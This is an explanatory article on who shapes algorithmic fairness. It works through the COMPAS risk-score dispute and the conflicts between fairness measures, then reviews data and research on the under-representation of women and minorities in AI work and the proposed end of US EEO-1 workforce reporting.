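# Who shapes algorithmic fairness: the exclusion of women and minorities from building AI systems, and the influence of companies on what counts as fair

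## What fairness in an algorithm means and who makes the choices

Algorithmic fairness is the study and practice of judging whether automated systems treat people or groups justly, and of correcting those that do not. Most of these systems use what an organisation knows about a person to predict how likely an outcome is, such as a borrower repaying a loan or an applicant doing well in a job. An official or a second program then acts on the estimate. Lenders, employers and advertisers use such systems, as do public bodies that decide on pretrial detention and welfare eligibility or screen families for child maltreatment. The subject is older than machine learning. In their catalogue of the field, *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) point out that psychologists have studied since the 1960s whether tests that predict success at school or work are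 fair.

A fairness measure is a number that compares a system's results across groups, such as men and women. Researchers have proposed many, and the same system can be fair by one and unfair by another. Someone must first decide what to predict, about whom and from which records, then choose a measure, and finally decide how large a gap is tolerable and what to do about a larger one. COMPAS, a risk-scoring program used in American courts, is the best-known case in which outsiders could examine many of these choices.

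### One risk score and the people behind it

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial product of the company Northpointe, now called equivant. In Broward County, Florida, most people who entered the jail in 2013 and 2014 answered a questionnaire, and the software turned their answers into scores from 1 to 10. One score was for "risk of recidivism", the risk that a person would return to crime. The county used the scores mainly to decide whether to release or detain defendants before trial. This account comes from *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, in which the American investigative newsroom ProPublica explained how it tested the program.

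Lawmakers, courts and the office that buys the tool normally make the first choice, which is its purpose. A pretrial decision has several purposes: to protect the public, to get defendants back to court, and to keep people out of jail who need not be there. A human judge may also consider that a defendant looks after children. A risk score covers only one or two of these considerations, usually arrest and failure to appear. The range of possible decisions also matters. Researchers often reduce it to "release" or "detain", which Mitchell and colleagues note leaves out options such as text-message reminders of court dates or help with transport and childcare. A fairness measure can show that a county distributes detention evenly, but not that a reminder would have been enough.

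The vendor normally picks the outcome to predict. Northpointe's user guide described this outcome as a new misdemeanor or felony offence within two years. Nobody can observe offences directly, so the company's validation study counted arrests that led to charges, and ProPublica also counted new arrests. Arrests miss many offences. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from another, the first group will look more criminal in the data than it is.

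Police and judges shape the data before any engineer sees it. Police decide whom to arrest, and so who gets a score. Judges decide whom to release, and only released people can be arrested again, so developers usually leave detained people out of the training data. Developers must then either apply the model to defendants unlike any in that data or assume that judges were right to detain those defendants. The vendor's staff choose the inputs and their weights within those limits. COMPAS drew on 137 questions, with answers taken from defendants or their criminal records. ProPublica reported that Northpointe, the vendor, treated the specific calculations as proprietary, so defendants could not see what determined their scores.

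Some choices about data are openly moral. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* describes one that a co-author saw firsthand, in which the designers of a pretrial tool put a time limit on missed court dates so that an old absence no longer counted against a defendant. The change expressed a view about how long a person should answer for a past failure and had nothing to do with accuracy.

A score also needs a cut-off. Northpointe labelled scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high, and judges decided what to do with the labels. Choosing a cut-off means weighing two kinds of mistake, because a lower one misses fewer people who go on to reoffend but wrongly flags more who do not. Chouldechova cites estimates that a miss costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as a false alarm, a range wide enough to justify very different cut-offs.

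Someone must also decide which groups to compare. In employment, credit and housing, discrimination law lists the protected characteristics. Elsewhere the choice falls to whoever runs the test, and ProPublica used the racial categories in the sheriff's records. Comparing one characteristic at a time can hide discrimination against people who belong to more than one group. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw analysed failed lawsuits by black women who could not prove sex discrimination, because white women were not affected, or race discrimination, because black men were not affected. In Broward County, 61.2% of the men with a high-risk label reoffended within two years, but only 47.5% of the women did, so the same label overstated the danger that women posed. A comparison by race would have missed this. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but the county did not use it.

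Someone must still choose the fairness measure, how large a gap to tolerate, and how to respond if the system fails. In some fields, the law settles some of these choices. Where it does not, the vendor, the buyer or an outside auditor applies its own standard. The response is usually up to the vendor, who can retrain the model or move the cut-off, or the buyer, who can stop using the product. The defendants whom COMPAS scored had no say in any of these choices.

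### The measures

The simplest measure ignores whether predictions come true. It compares selection rates, a group's selection rate being the share of its members who receive the favourable decision:

selection rate = people in the group who receive the favourable decision ÷ all people in the group

Demographic parity requires the rate of favourable decisions to be equal across groups. People who support it may distrust the recorded outcomes, or may think the differences in outcomes between groups are unjust and should not be carried into decisions, even if the records are accurate.

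Exact equality is rare, so users need a way to express the size of the gap. The usual one is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group with the highest rate

Suppose an employer interviews 50 of 100 male applicants and 35 of 100 female applicants. The selection rates are 50% and 35%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a US enforcement guideline, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination, so this employer could be asked to justify the difference. Vendors of hiring software have often used the rule.

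The 0.8 threshold is a convention that officials can withdraw. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, and its official standing is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the US government on the law, concluded that the Guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the act in the workplace, has since sent the White House a plan to rescind the Guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

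Other measures take account of what happened afterwards. They start from four counts. For a risk score, a "positive" is a high-risk label, which is bad news for the person who gets it:

- true positives (TP): people with a high-risk label who reoffend
- false positives (FP): people with a high-risk label who do not
- false negatives (FN): people with a low-risk label who reoffend
- true negatives (TN): people with a low-risk label who do not

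Equalized odds requires two rates to be equal across groups:

true-positive rate = TP ÷ (TP + FN)

false-positive rate (FPR) = FP ÷ (FP + TN)

The false-negative rate (FNR) is one minus the true-positive rate, so equalized odds amounts to equal error rates of both kinds. Predictive parity requires that a positive prediction be right equally often in each group. The number to compare is the positive predictive value (PPV):

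PPV = TP ÷ (TP + FP)

Equalized odds and predictive parity sound alike, but they address different people's concerns. Mitchell and colleagues associate equalized odds with the people whom a system evaluates. A defendant who will stay out of trouble wants to know the chance of being labeled high-risk anyway, and whether that chance depends on race. They associate predictive parity with the decision-maker. A judge, who sees the label but doesn't know what the defendant will do, wants "high risk" to mean the same thing whatever the defendant's race.

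### Why the measures conflict

It would be convenient to require all of these at once. Chouldechova showed with a single formula why that usually fails. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. In a group of n people, pn reoffend, and the system catches pn × (1 − FNR) of them. These are the true positives. By the definition of PPV, each true positive brings with it (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV false positives. Dividing the false positives by the (1 − p)n people who do not reoffend gives

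FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors are the same for both. If their base rates differ, the first factor differs, so their false-positive rates must differ too.

For example, a system could have a positive predictive value (PPV) of 60% and a false negative rate (FNR) of 40% in each of two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
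|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, labelled high risk | 300 | 180 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Of these, labelled high risk | 200 | 120 |
| PPV | 300 ÷ 500 = 60% | 180 ÷ 300 = 60% |
| FPR | 200 ÷ 500 = 40% | 120 ÷ 700 ≈ 17% |

A harmless member of the first group is more than twice as likely to get a high-risk label as a harmless member of the second, even though the calculation doesn't use group membership and the label is equally reliable for both groups. The system also fails demographic parity, since it labels 50% of one group high risk and 30% of the other.

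A designer can choose which measure differs between the groups. One option is to lower the first group's FPR to 17% while holding PPV at 60%, but by the formula its FNR then rises to about 74%, so the system misses about three in four of that group's reoffenders. Another is to give up predictive parity. If both groups had an FNR of 40% and an FPR of 17%, a high-risk label would be right about 78% of the time in the first group and 60% of the time in the second, and a judge who knew this would have a reason to read the same label differently by race. Chouldechova thinks giving up predictive parity may be preferable in at least some cases, for instance by setting different cut-offs for different groups.

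Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, independently reached a similar result for scores instead of yes-or-no labels. Their first condition is that a score must be calibrated within each group, so that about 30% of the people who get a score of 30% reoffend. The second is that people who reoffend must have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who do not reoffend must too. A score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or both groups reoffend at the same rate.

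Let x be the average score of reoffenders in a group, y the average score of everyone else in it, and p the group's base rate, the share who reoffend. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x). If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 1 and y = 0. The argument doesn't depend on how the scores were produced, so it applies to a panel of human judges as much as to a computer.

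Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a system can come very close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups have nearly equal base rates. But Chouldechova found in the COMPAS data that a modest difference in PPV between groups, of 5 to 12.5 percentage points, allows quite a wide range of possible error rates. How large a gap to tolerate may therefore matter as much in practice as which measure to use, and it gets much less attention.

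### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016, ProPublica called COMPAS biased against black people. It had obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and matched them with later criminal records. It counted any medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of black defendants had received such a score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 48% of white defendants had received a low score, compared with 28% of black defendants.

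Northpointe, now equivant, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong statistics. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company objects that those statistics didn't account for the two groups' different base rates. It considered predictive parity the right test, and COMPAS came close to passing it. In ProPublica's own tables, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants with a medium or high score went on to reoffend.

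Both sets of figures were correct, and the formula connects them. In ProPublica's data, the base rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If COMPAS's PPV and FNR had been 61% and 37% for both groups, as they were across all defendants, the false-positive rates would have been about 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The actual rates were 45% and 23%, so roughly three quarters of the gap follows from the base rates if PPVs and FNRs must be equal. Northpointe was right about the source of most of the gap, but the gap can still harm black defendants. Chouldechova showed that if a high-risk label brings a heavier penalty, the average difference in penalty between groups, among people who would not have reoffended, is the difference in false-positive rates multiplied by the extra penalty. With ProPublica's rates and an extra year in jail, black defendants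 who would not have reoffended would serve about two and a half months more, on average, than their white counterparts.

Some critics also objected that ProPublica's cut-off was too low, but Chouldechova found a significant imbalance at a much higher one as well. A later re-analysis, *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), identified a mistake in how ProPublica had built its data set, which inflated the two-year recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake changes the predictive values but has little effect on the false-positive and false-negative rates, on which the accusation mainly rested.

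Neither better data nor better mathematics would have settled the argument, because with unequal base rates and imperfect prediction, a tool that satisfied Northpointe's measure was bound to fail ProPublica's. Choosing between the measures means deciding whether it is worse for a label to mean different things for different groups or for innocent people in one group to be wrongly flagged more often. The choice also depends on what the label is for. Federal probation officers use a similar score to decide who needs help staying out of trouble, and in that setting a false alarm may benefit the person flagged. The base rates themselves are also open to dispute because they are rates of arrest. Someone who believes that police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct will not accept them as a neutral starting point, and the formula cannot be used to test that belief. Kleinberg and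 colleagues declined to recommend one definition over another. Chouldechova described fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, but warned against abandoning data-driven tools, which tend to predict more accurately than professionals do.

Chiodo (2026) still uses the dispute to teach Cambridge students, taking them through the same error rates in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*. The dispute also prompted much research on the measures, and rather less on who chooses among them. In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) analysed the papers from the first four years of the field's main conference and found that quantitative work on fairness had crowded out discussion of policy and governance. They also surveyed people connected with the conference. Only 60 of the 918 people they contacted replied, some of whom worried about the conference's ties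 to industry.

In Broward County, the vendor chose what to predict and kept its calculations secret, the county chose which version to buy, and a newsroom supplied the test that the public remembers. Different people and organizations make these choices for other systems, but for any system one can ask who takes part and whose interests set the terms.

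## How many women and minorities build AI systems

Nobody keeps a full count of the people who build AI systems. The best figures on jobs come from LinkedIn's analysis of its members' profiles, and the best figures on students come from a yearly survey of university computing departments in the United States and Canada. According to these figures, women are about a quarter of new hires into AI jobs in the United States and about a quarter of computer science doctoral students. The US government also collects the race and sex of employees at large companies, but its job categories are too broad to identify AI staff, and it has proposed to stop collecting this data. The information on race is much poorer, and there is almost none on disability or caste.

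### Women in AI jobs

In August 2026 LinkedIn published an analysis of about 15,000 companies in 27 countries, with separate figures for hiring in the United States. The table draws on accounts of the analysis in Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom*, an article by the journalist Josie Cox, and Carrier Management (2026), a magazine for insurance executives.

| Who is counted | Where | Women's share |
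|---|---|---|
| New hires into jobs outside AI, 2025 | US | 50% |
| New hires into AI jobs, 2025 | US | 26% |
| New hires as "member of technical staff", 2025 | US | 18% |
| Data annotators | US | about 50% |
| People in AI jobs at companies that are not AI companies | 27 countries | 31% |
| People in AI jobs at AI companies | 27 countries | 27% |
| Top executives at AI companies | 27 countries | 13% |

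AI labs often give the title "member of technical staff" to people who combine research with engineering, and the median advertised salary is $223,000. Median pay is $51,000 for data annotators, who label the examples that models learn from. HRD's *Women 'remain underrepresented' in AI roles despite jobs boom* reports LinkedIn's explanation that annotation requires less specialised education and that the work is hourly and often remote, which makes it easier to combine with caring for a family.

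Annotators affect what a model learns, but they usually follow labelling rules others wrote. A member of technical staff is more likely to decide what the model should predict or how to test the result. LinkedIn counts annotation as an AI role, so if its hiring total includes annotators, women's share of other AI hires must be somewhat below 26%.

LinkedIn calls a company an AI company if at least a tenth of its jobs are AI jobs, as Cox explains. Amazon probably would not qualify, because its warehouse workers far outnumber its AI researchers. Some of the people in the 31% row may therefore work for very large AI developers.

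What counts as an AI job is less clear. Axios and Cox write of AI roles and occupations, which suggests that LinkedIn sorted people by job title. Burleigh (2026), in *Women only accounted for 26% of hires in jobs with AI skills*, describes the same 26% as women's share of hires into jobs that require AI skills, which could include a marketing job that requires using a chatbot. The titles LinkedIn singles out, such as "head of AI", fit the narrower reading better. To determine gender, LinkedIn's researchers have usually relied on the pronouns in a member's profile or guessed from the first name, and have left out anyone they could not classify as a man or a woman.

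The 13% is the hardest number in the table to interpret because sources describe it differently. HRD describes it as women's share of top executive posts at AI companies, Burleigh as their share of technology-related top executive posts at those companies, and Cox as their share of executive AI roles. A finance chief would belong in HRD's count but not in Cox's. Carrier Management puts the equivalent share outside AI at about 19%, and cites a different study that gives 22% for technology, information and media companies as a whole. Women's share is low under all three descriptions, but the size of the gap between AI and other industries is uncertain.

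LinkedIn also estimated these gaps after accounting for factors such as country and kind of work, which could explain some of them. After this adjustment, women's share was nearly 10 percentage points lower in AI jobs than in other jobs, about 5 points lower at AI companies than elsewhere, and about 15 points lower in top executive posts than in more junior ones. Women hold only 29% of entry-level AI jobs at AI companies, compared with 27% across all levels, so promotion cannot be the whole problem.

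According to Cox, the pattern held in virtually every country that LinkedIn studied. Comparisons between countries are uncertain, because LinkedIn has data only on its own members, and membership is much more common in some countries and professions than in others. The company closed its jobs app for mainland China in 2023, so its data probably omit much of the Chinese AI workforce.

Other LinkedIn figures are nearer to 30%, mostly because they count different people. Women hold 31% of leadership roles involving AI, for example, but that figure covers only jobs from director level up, where women hold 39% of jobs overall. LinkedIn also counts people with AI skills, and women were less than a third of them in 2025, according to Down To Earth's *AI risks deepening gender gaps in workforce, warns World Economic Forum*. Members add skills to their own profiles, as the methods note *LinkedIn data*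 on the OECD's AI website explains, so this count can include people who don't have AI jobs.

Between 2018 and 2025, the gender gap in AI skills narrowed in 74 of the 75 economies in the skills data. It is less clear how much this has changed who works in AI labs, since people can add a skill to a profile much faster than they can change occupation.

Many of the published numbers also come from a single source, LinkedIn. It has long supplied data for the World Economic Forum's yearly report on the gender gap (World Economic Forum, 2025), so agreement between the two organisations' figures is weak confirmation. LinkedIn belongs to Microsoft, a large employer of AI staff.

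### Women in doctoral programmes

AI labs recruit many of their researchers from doctoral programmes in computer science. The Computing Research Association (CRA) asks departments about their students every year in its Taulbee Survey. Among people who earned computing doctorates in the United States and whose next job was known, 61.4% went into industry in 2025.

That year, departments reported the gender of 15,399 computer science doctoral students, of whom 3,846 (25.0%) were women. They did not report the gender of another 1,590. Women's share of all the students would be 22.6% if those 1,590 were all men and 32.0% if they were all women, well below half in either case.

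In information science, which deals more with how people and organisations use data and technology, women were 51.6% of doctoral students of known gender. But the survey counted only 1,158 students in that field, compared with 16,989 in computer science, so combining the two fields raises women's share only to about 27%.

Admissions decisions do not seem to keep the number of women down, since most of the imbalance is already there when people apply. Across the computing fields, women were 24% of applicants of known gender and 26% of those who received an offer, although the two figures come from slightly different sets of departments.

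At the 63 departments and schools that CRA could follow from 2020 to 2025, total enrolment in computer science doctorates grew by 24.8%. The number of women rose, but their share stayed about the same.

### Race and the choice of denominator

The Taulbee Survey counted 210 black US residents among computer science doctoral students in 2025. They were 5.0% of the 4,196 US residents whose race was known, and 1.2% of all 16,989 students. The full total also includes 734 US residents whose race was unknown, 9,714 students who were not US residents, and 2,345 for whom departments did not report residency.

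| US residents, by race or ethnicity | Students | Share of all students | Share of US residents of known race |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,163 | 12.7% | 51.5% |
| Asian | 1,320 | 7.8% | 31.5% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 307 | 1.8% | 7.3% |
| Black | 210 | 1.2% | 5.0% |
| More than one race | 158 | 0.9% | 3.8% |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 28 | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Indigenous or Alaska Native | 10 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

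Both percentages are correct, so choosing between them can make the problem look larger or smaller. The low shares of the total mainly reflect how many students come from abroad. White US residents are also only 12.7% of all students, which does not show that universities shut them out. The survey does not break down students from abroad by race, so it does not count a Nigerian student as black or an Indian student as Asian.

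The 5.0% figure is the better measure of whether black Americans, who make up about 13% of the US population, have the same chance as others of entering the field. The 1.2% figure is more useful for estimating how many people working in a lab will be black Americans. A lab that hires from these programmes and tests its products on Americans will have very few staff who know black American life at first hand, even if they come from many countries.

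The numbers are even smaller for people who belong to two of these groups. Across the whole survey, computer science departments recorded 58 doctoral students as black women and US residents. Information science had 44, though it had only about a fifteenth as many students overall. Black students made up 14% of the US residents of known race in information science, nearly three times their share in computer science.

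The main US source on the race of people already at work is a form called the EEO-1. Since 1966 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has required private employers with at least 100 employees, and federal contractors with at least 50, to report each year how many men and women of each race they employ in ten job categories. None of the categories is specific to AI or even to software. Machine-learning researchers and accountants are both counted as "professionals", so the form cannot show how many black or Hispanic people build AI systems.

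Savage and Olson (2026) report in *Federal civil rights agency votes to scrap 60-year-old workforce diversity reporting rule* that white men made up a third of the workforce at the companies surveyed in 2023 but held 52.7% of executive and senior management jobs. Women held 34.5% of those jobs, up from 29.2% a decade earlier. White and Asian women's share of those jobs had caught up with their share of the overall workforce, while black and Hispanic women and men remained below theirs. These figures cover all industries, and AI companies may be better or worse.

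### People whom the figures miss

The Commission removed the option of reporting non-binary employees on the EEO-1 in 2025, a year after it added a "Middle Eastern or North African" category, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). The Taulbee Survey has a "nonbinary/other" category, which included 44 computer science doctoral students in 2025, or 0.3% of those whose gender was known.

The form does not record disability. The EEOC (2026) acknowledges that it has never introduced reporting requirements under the Americans with Disabilities Act, although that law gave it the power to do so. The form does not record caste either, even though many people in the American technology industry have family origins in India. The Commission points out that the form puts Koreans and Indians in one group and so cannot be used to compare them. The form is even less suited to comparing Indians with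 one another.

The law forbids the Commission to publish an individual company's EEO-1 form, so outsiders can see an AI lab's form only if the company releases it. Even that form would group the people who train models with the company's lawyers. Contractors who label data for a lab would normally be missing from its form because they are not its employees. Many annotators in poorer countries are also unlikely to have LinkedIn profiles.

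### The shrinking record

Large technology companies have published their own diversity reports, some of which separated technical staff from everyone else. Google, Microsoft and Meta stopped in 2025, when many companies were also dropping diversity hiring goals, while Apple, Amazon and Nvidia continued. Savage and Olson report that 24 companies in the S&P 100, an index of the largest US public companies across industries, disclosed their EEO-1 data in 2024 but not in 2025, though 60 still disclosed it. Conservative advocates and the Trump administration had been using such disclosures to argue that companies discriminate in favour of women and minorities.

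On 21 July 2026 the Commission voted 2–1 to propose abolishing the EEO-1, along with similar forms for unions, schools, and state and local governments. Its main argument is constitutional. The form makes employers sort their staff by race, and the government may use racial classifications only when they are narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. The Commission thinks collecting this data every year from every large employer fails that test, because most of them face no accusation. It prefers to request records when it investigates a particular complaint.

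The Commission also argues that the form focuses on women and minorities, whereas the Supreme Court held in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) that the law protects members of majority groups on the same terms. It calls the racial categories arbitrary, noting that employers originally classified people by looking at them, and that people of Southeast Asian origin at first had no minority category, were then classified as white on some of the Commission's forms, and were later classified as Asian.

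The Commission's third concern is that an employer who sees an imbalance in the numbers may illegally hire or promote by race to correct it. One of its examples is a lawsuit in which a white man says IBM dismissed him at a time when its executives had financial incentives to meet racial and gender targets. The proposal also cites the Justice Department's June 2026 opinion against disparate impact, the legal doctrine under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects. Finally, the Commission cites the expense of the EEO-1, which costs the agency about $3.9 million a year to run. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, put employers' costs for the reports at hundreds of millions of dollars.

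Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat on the Commission, voted against the proposal. Former Democratic commissioners and agency lawyers called the claim about misuse "unsupported speculation". They argued that the data lead companies to look for unnecessary barriers in hiring and promotion. The Commission has used the forms to set enforcement priorities and to inform some investigations. Before the vote, ten Democratic lawmakers urged it to go ahead with the annual collection, and Kotagal's motion to double the 30-day comment period failed, according to Madison365.

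The Commission is right that a statistical imbalance can have an innocent explanation, as federal courts have repeatedly said. That is a good reason not to find an employer guilty of discrimination based on its EEO-1 form, but a much weaker reason to stop measuring whether black women's share of senior jobs is rising across the economy. Flawed categories are as much a reason to revise the form as to abolish it. The evidence of misuse is thin, since the employment cases the Commission cites mostly concern diversity programmes and targets, and the Commission does not show that the form caused them.

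The comment period closed on 24 August 2026, and no final rule appears to have followed. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg tells its clients that employers must still file until one does. A court challenge could delay or reverse the change. The Commission had not released the 2024 data by the time of the vote, so the newest public figures were from 2023.

Some states and cities have their own reporting rules, including California, where many AI companies are based. Employers everywhere will probably keep collecting the data too, because they need it to defend themselves in discrimination lawsuits and because Lucas has said that the Commission will still demand data in its investigations. If the rule takes effect, companies will still have most of the information, but researchers and job applicants will have to rely on what those companies or the states choose to publish.

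## Why women and minorities are missing from the field

Technology companies often say they employ few women and minorities because few study computing, an explanation known as the pipeline problem. In *Discriminating Systems*, West, Whittaker and Crawford (2019) instead blame biased hiring, unfair pay and harassment at the companies. Both explanations are partly right. Most of the gap between men and women exists before anyone applies for a job, but employers also treat equally qualified people differently, and some people probably stay away because they expect unequal treatment.

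### What would tell the explanations apart

Counting workers cannot show which explanation is right, because both predict a low share of women. The EEOC's *High Tech, Low Inclusion* (2024) covers 56 occupations in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). Women held less than a quarter of these jobs, though they are almost half of the US workforce, and their share had barely changed since 2005. The trade publication TechTarget noted that the EEOC did not explain why.

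If the only problem is a short supply of qualified women and minorities, we would expect companies that recruit from the same pool to employ similar shares of both, and more female graduates to eventually lead to more female employees. If workplaces are to blame, we would expect those shares to differ between companies with the same pool, employers to treat equally qualified applicants differently by sex or race, and women to leave more often than men in similar jobs.

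In 2016, Facebook's chief diversity officer wrote that representation would depend on more people gaining skills through public education. That year, 91 large technology companies based in Silicon Valley hired a higher percentage of black, Latino and multiracial staff than Facebook did, according to figures that West and colleagues take from the Center for Investigative Reporting. Facebook may have been filling more specialised jobs, but a general shortage of skilled candidates does not explain why it lagged behind these companies.

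European figures also suggest that a shortage of female graduates is not the only reason women are missing from the field. McKinsey's *Women in tech and AI in Europe* finds no link across EU countries between women's share of STEM graduates and their share of the technology workforce. In Sweden and France, women make up nearly 40% of STEM graduates but a quarter or less of technology workers. In Finland and Latvia, they make up less than 35% of STEM graduates but 35% to 40% of technology workers. However, STEM includes subjects such as biology that rarely lead to programming jobs, so a country can have many female STEM graduates but few in computing.

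Other evidence supports the pipeline explanation, that too few women train for the field. Women's share of new hires into AI jobs in the United States is close to their share of computer science doctoral students. The comparison is rough because many AI workers have no doctorate, but it suggests that hiring does not greatly reduce women's share.

West and colleagues also argue that decades of research on the pipeline have brought almost no progress. This argument is weaker, because companies spent so little on the problem and better-funded programmes may still work. In 2017, 32 leading technology companies gave about $500 million to charitable causes, but only $335,000 of that went to programmes that encourage women and girls of colour to enter technology.

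The two explanations also overlap, because people decide what to study and where to apply partly based on how they expect employers to treat them. *Discrimination, Rejection, and Willingness to Apply* (Boring, Coffman and colleagues, 2025) simulated a labour market in which participants could apply for a coding task. When résumés hid gender and age, people who did not fit the stereotype of a coder were more likely to apply. A company that looks only at its applicants would wrongly conclude that such people were not interested.

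### School and university

In Europe, girls are about half of the pupils who do well in STEM subjects early in secondary school but about a third of those who start a STEM bachelor's degree, according to McKinsey. Ability in those subjects therefore does not explain the drop. Women's share then stays roughly stable through university.

Differences in preference explain part of the drop, but preferences vary from place to place. In Malaysia, half of computer science students are women. West and colleagues report that students there told a researcher the subject suits women because it leads to indoor office work. That is also a gender stereotype, but it draws women into the field, unlike the Western image of the programmer as an asocial man.

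Boys tend to get more access to computers at home and at school, so more of them arrive at university able to program, and women in the same classes feel they are always behind. At Carnegie Mellon University, a leading centre of AI research, many women started computer science with high confidence and lost it over the first two years, even when their grades did not justify it. Harassment adds to the pressure on women. A review by the US National Academies found that between 20% and 50% of female STEM students had experienced it.

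Much of this research relies on students' self-reports, often from small samples at one university. It identifies what discourages women better than it measures how many leave for each reason.

### Recruitment

Researchers can test for discrimination directly by sending employers invented applications in which only the name differs systematically. Weisshaar, Chavez and Hutt (2024) did this for software engineering in *Hiring Discrimination Under Pressures to Diversify*, sending more than 11,000 applications to jobs advertised in the 40 largest US metropolitan areas. They randomly gave each application a name that suggested a black or white man or woman.

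For every 100 callbacks white men received for junior jobs, white women received about 83, black women 74 and black men 67, according to the Carolina Population Center. The qualifications did not depend on the name, so differences in supply or preference cannot explain these gaps. For senior jobs, the researchers found no discrimination against black applicants, and employers favoured white women over white men.

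To find out why, the researchers interviewed more than 60 recruiters and others with experience of screening applicants. Many companies were under pressure to diversify, especially in visible senior jobs, where few women or black people applied. A recruiter who doubted a woman's technical skill might still value her contribution to the company's diversity figures, but this outweighed the doubt only in senior hiring. The researchers argue that white women benefited most because employers saw them as a less disruptive way to become more diverse.

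Two other experiments found bias in how employers screen applicants. In one, recruiters rated résumés they knew were invented, and University of Pennsylvania researchers used the ratings to match them with real students. For STEM jobs, the recruiters rated a woman or minority candidate with a perfect 4.0 grade average the same as a white man with a 3.75, according to Knowledge at Wharton. In a larger experiment, which involved more than 83,000 applications to Fortune 500 companies for entry-level jobs of many kinds, black applicants received 21 fewer callbacks per 1,000 applications than white applicants, TechTarget reports.

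Interviews are harder to study because candidates perform differently. *Decoding Gender Bias in Interviews* (Amer, Craig and Van Effenterre, 2025) analysed about 60,000 mock video interviews from a website where software engineers practise by interviewing each other. Women's code received ratings 12% of a standard deviation lower than men's. If ratings follow a bell curve, that puts the average woman at about the 45th percentile of men. The gap remained between women and men whose code was equally good by an objective measure.

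They then ran two experiments. In the first, some pairs of users could run automated tests that showed whether the code worked. Ratings rose for everyone, but the gap stayed the same, so the cause was probably not a mistaken belief that women's code works less well. In the second, computer science students rated code from the site without seeing the interview. Some saw the coder's first name and others saw only initials, and neither group rated women's code lower.

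The gap therefore seems to come from the live conversation. The gap grew by 2.6% of a standard deviation with each extra 15 minutes, and it was twice as large among interviewers who had studied in regions with stronger implicit bias against women in science. In videos from a similar site, a language model scored interviewers as more condescending and impatient with women. Women also apologised more, and apologising was associated with lower ratings, but the videos cannot show whether the apologies lowered the ratings or the harsh treatment caused both.

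These were practice sessions, and no job depended on them. A woman's name made no difference to how students rated code, although it reduced callbacks in Weisshaar's experiment. A recruiter reading a résumé has to guess how well someone programs, which leaves more room for stereotypes than judging a finished program does.

### Pay, assignment and promotion

The best evidence on pay in software comes from the economist Nina Roussille, who studied a recruitment site where engineers had to state the salary they wanted. Women asked for 2.9% less than men with similar résumés and received final offers that were 1.4% lower. The difference in requests explained the whole gap in offers. Both gaps disappeared when the site began to fill in the answer box with the median salary offered to similar candidates. Employers were responding to the requests, so they may not have meant to discriminate, but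 they still offered women less than men with similar qualifications.

The jobs people do account for a much larger difference in pay. In McKinsey's European data, women hold 53% of design jobs but 33% of jobs in AI, data and analytics, 17% in software engineering and 13% in infrastructure. Design makes up only 5% of the technology workforce and rarely leads to the most senior jobs. Women also do more unrewarded work within a job. They receive 44% more requests than men to volunteer for tasks that don't count in performance reviews, such as organising events or settling conflicts.

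Women's share also shrinks with rank. In AI, data and analytics, it is 11 percentage points lower among managers than among entry-level staff, and 16 points lower among top executives. These figures come from a snapshot of about 1.55 million profiles and do not track individual careers, so some of the gap may reflect who entered the field decades ago. Discrimination in outside recruitment seems a less likely cause, at least in the United States, because Weisshaar and colleagues found that employers favoured white women for senior jobs. This suggests that the gap arises from promotion inside companies, or from women leaving before they are senior enough to apply.

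### Departure

Women's share of core technology jobs in Europe fell from 22% in 2023 to 19% in 2025. Desmarais reports in *Why women are disappearing from Europe's tech workforce* that workplace culture is the main reason women leave. McKinsey, the article's source, calls culture the strongest predictor of whether women stay. It bases this on interviews and a survey in which 49% of women had experienced sexism or bias in the past year and 82% felt they had to prove themselves more than men, but it does not compare women who left with women who stayed.

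Women's share may have fallen because companies hired fewer women or cut more of the jobs that women held, rather than because more women quit. Entry-level jobs for women fell by 13% in software engineering and 17% in product development between 2024 and 2025. AI is a partial exception, since women's share of jobs in AI, data and analytics rose by 3 percentage points between 2023 and 2025. But in the last year of that period, entry-level demand grew faster for men (11%) than for women (7%).

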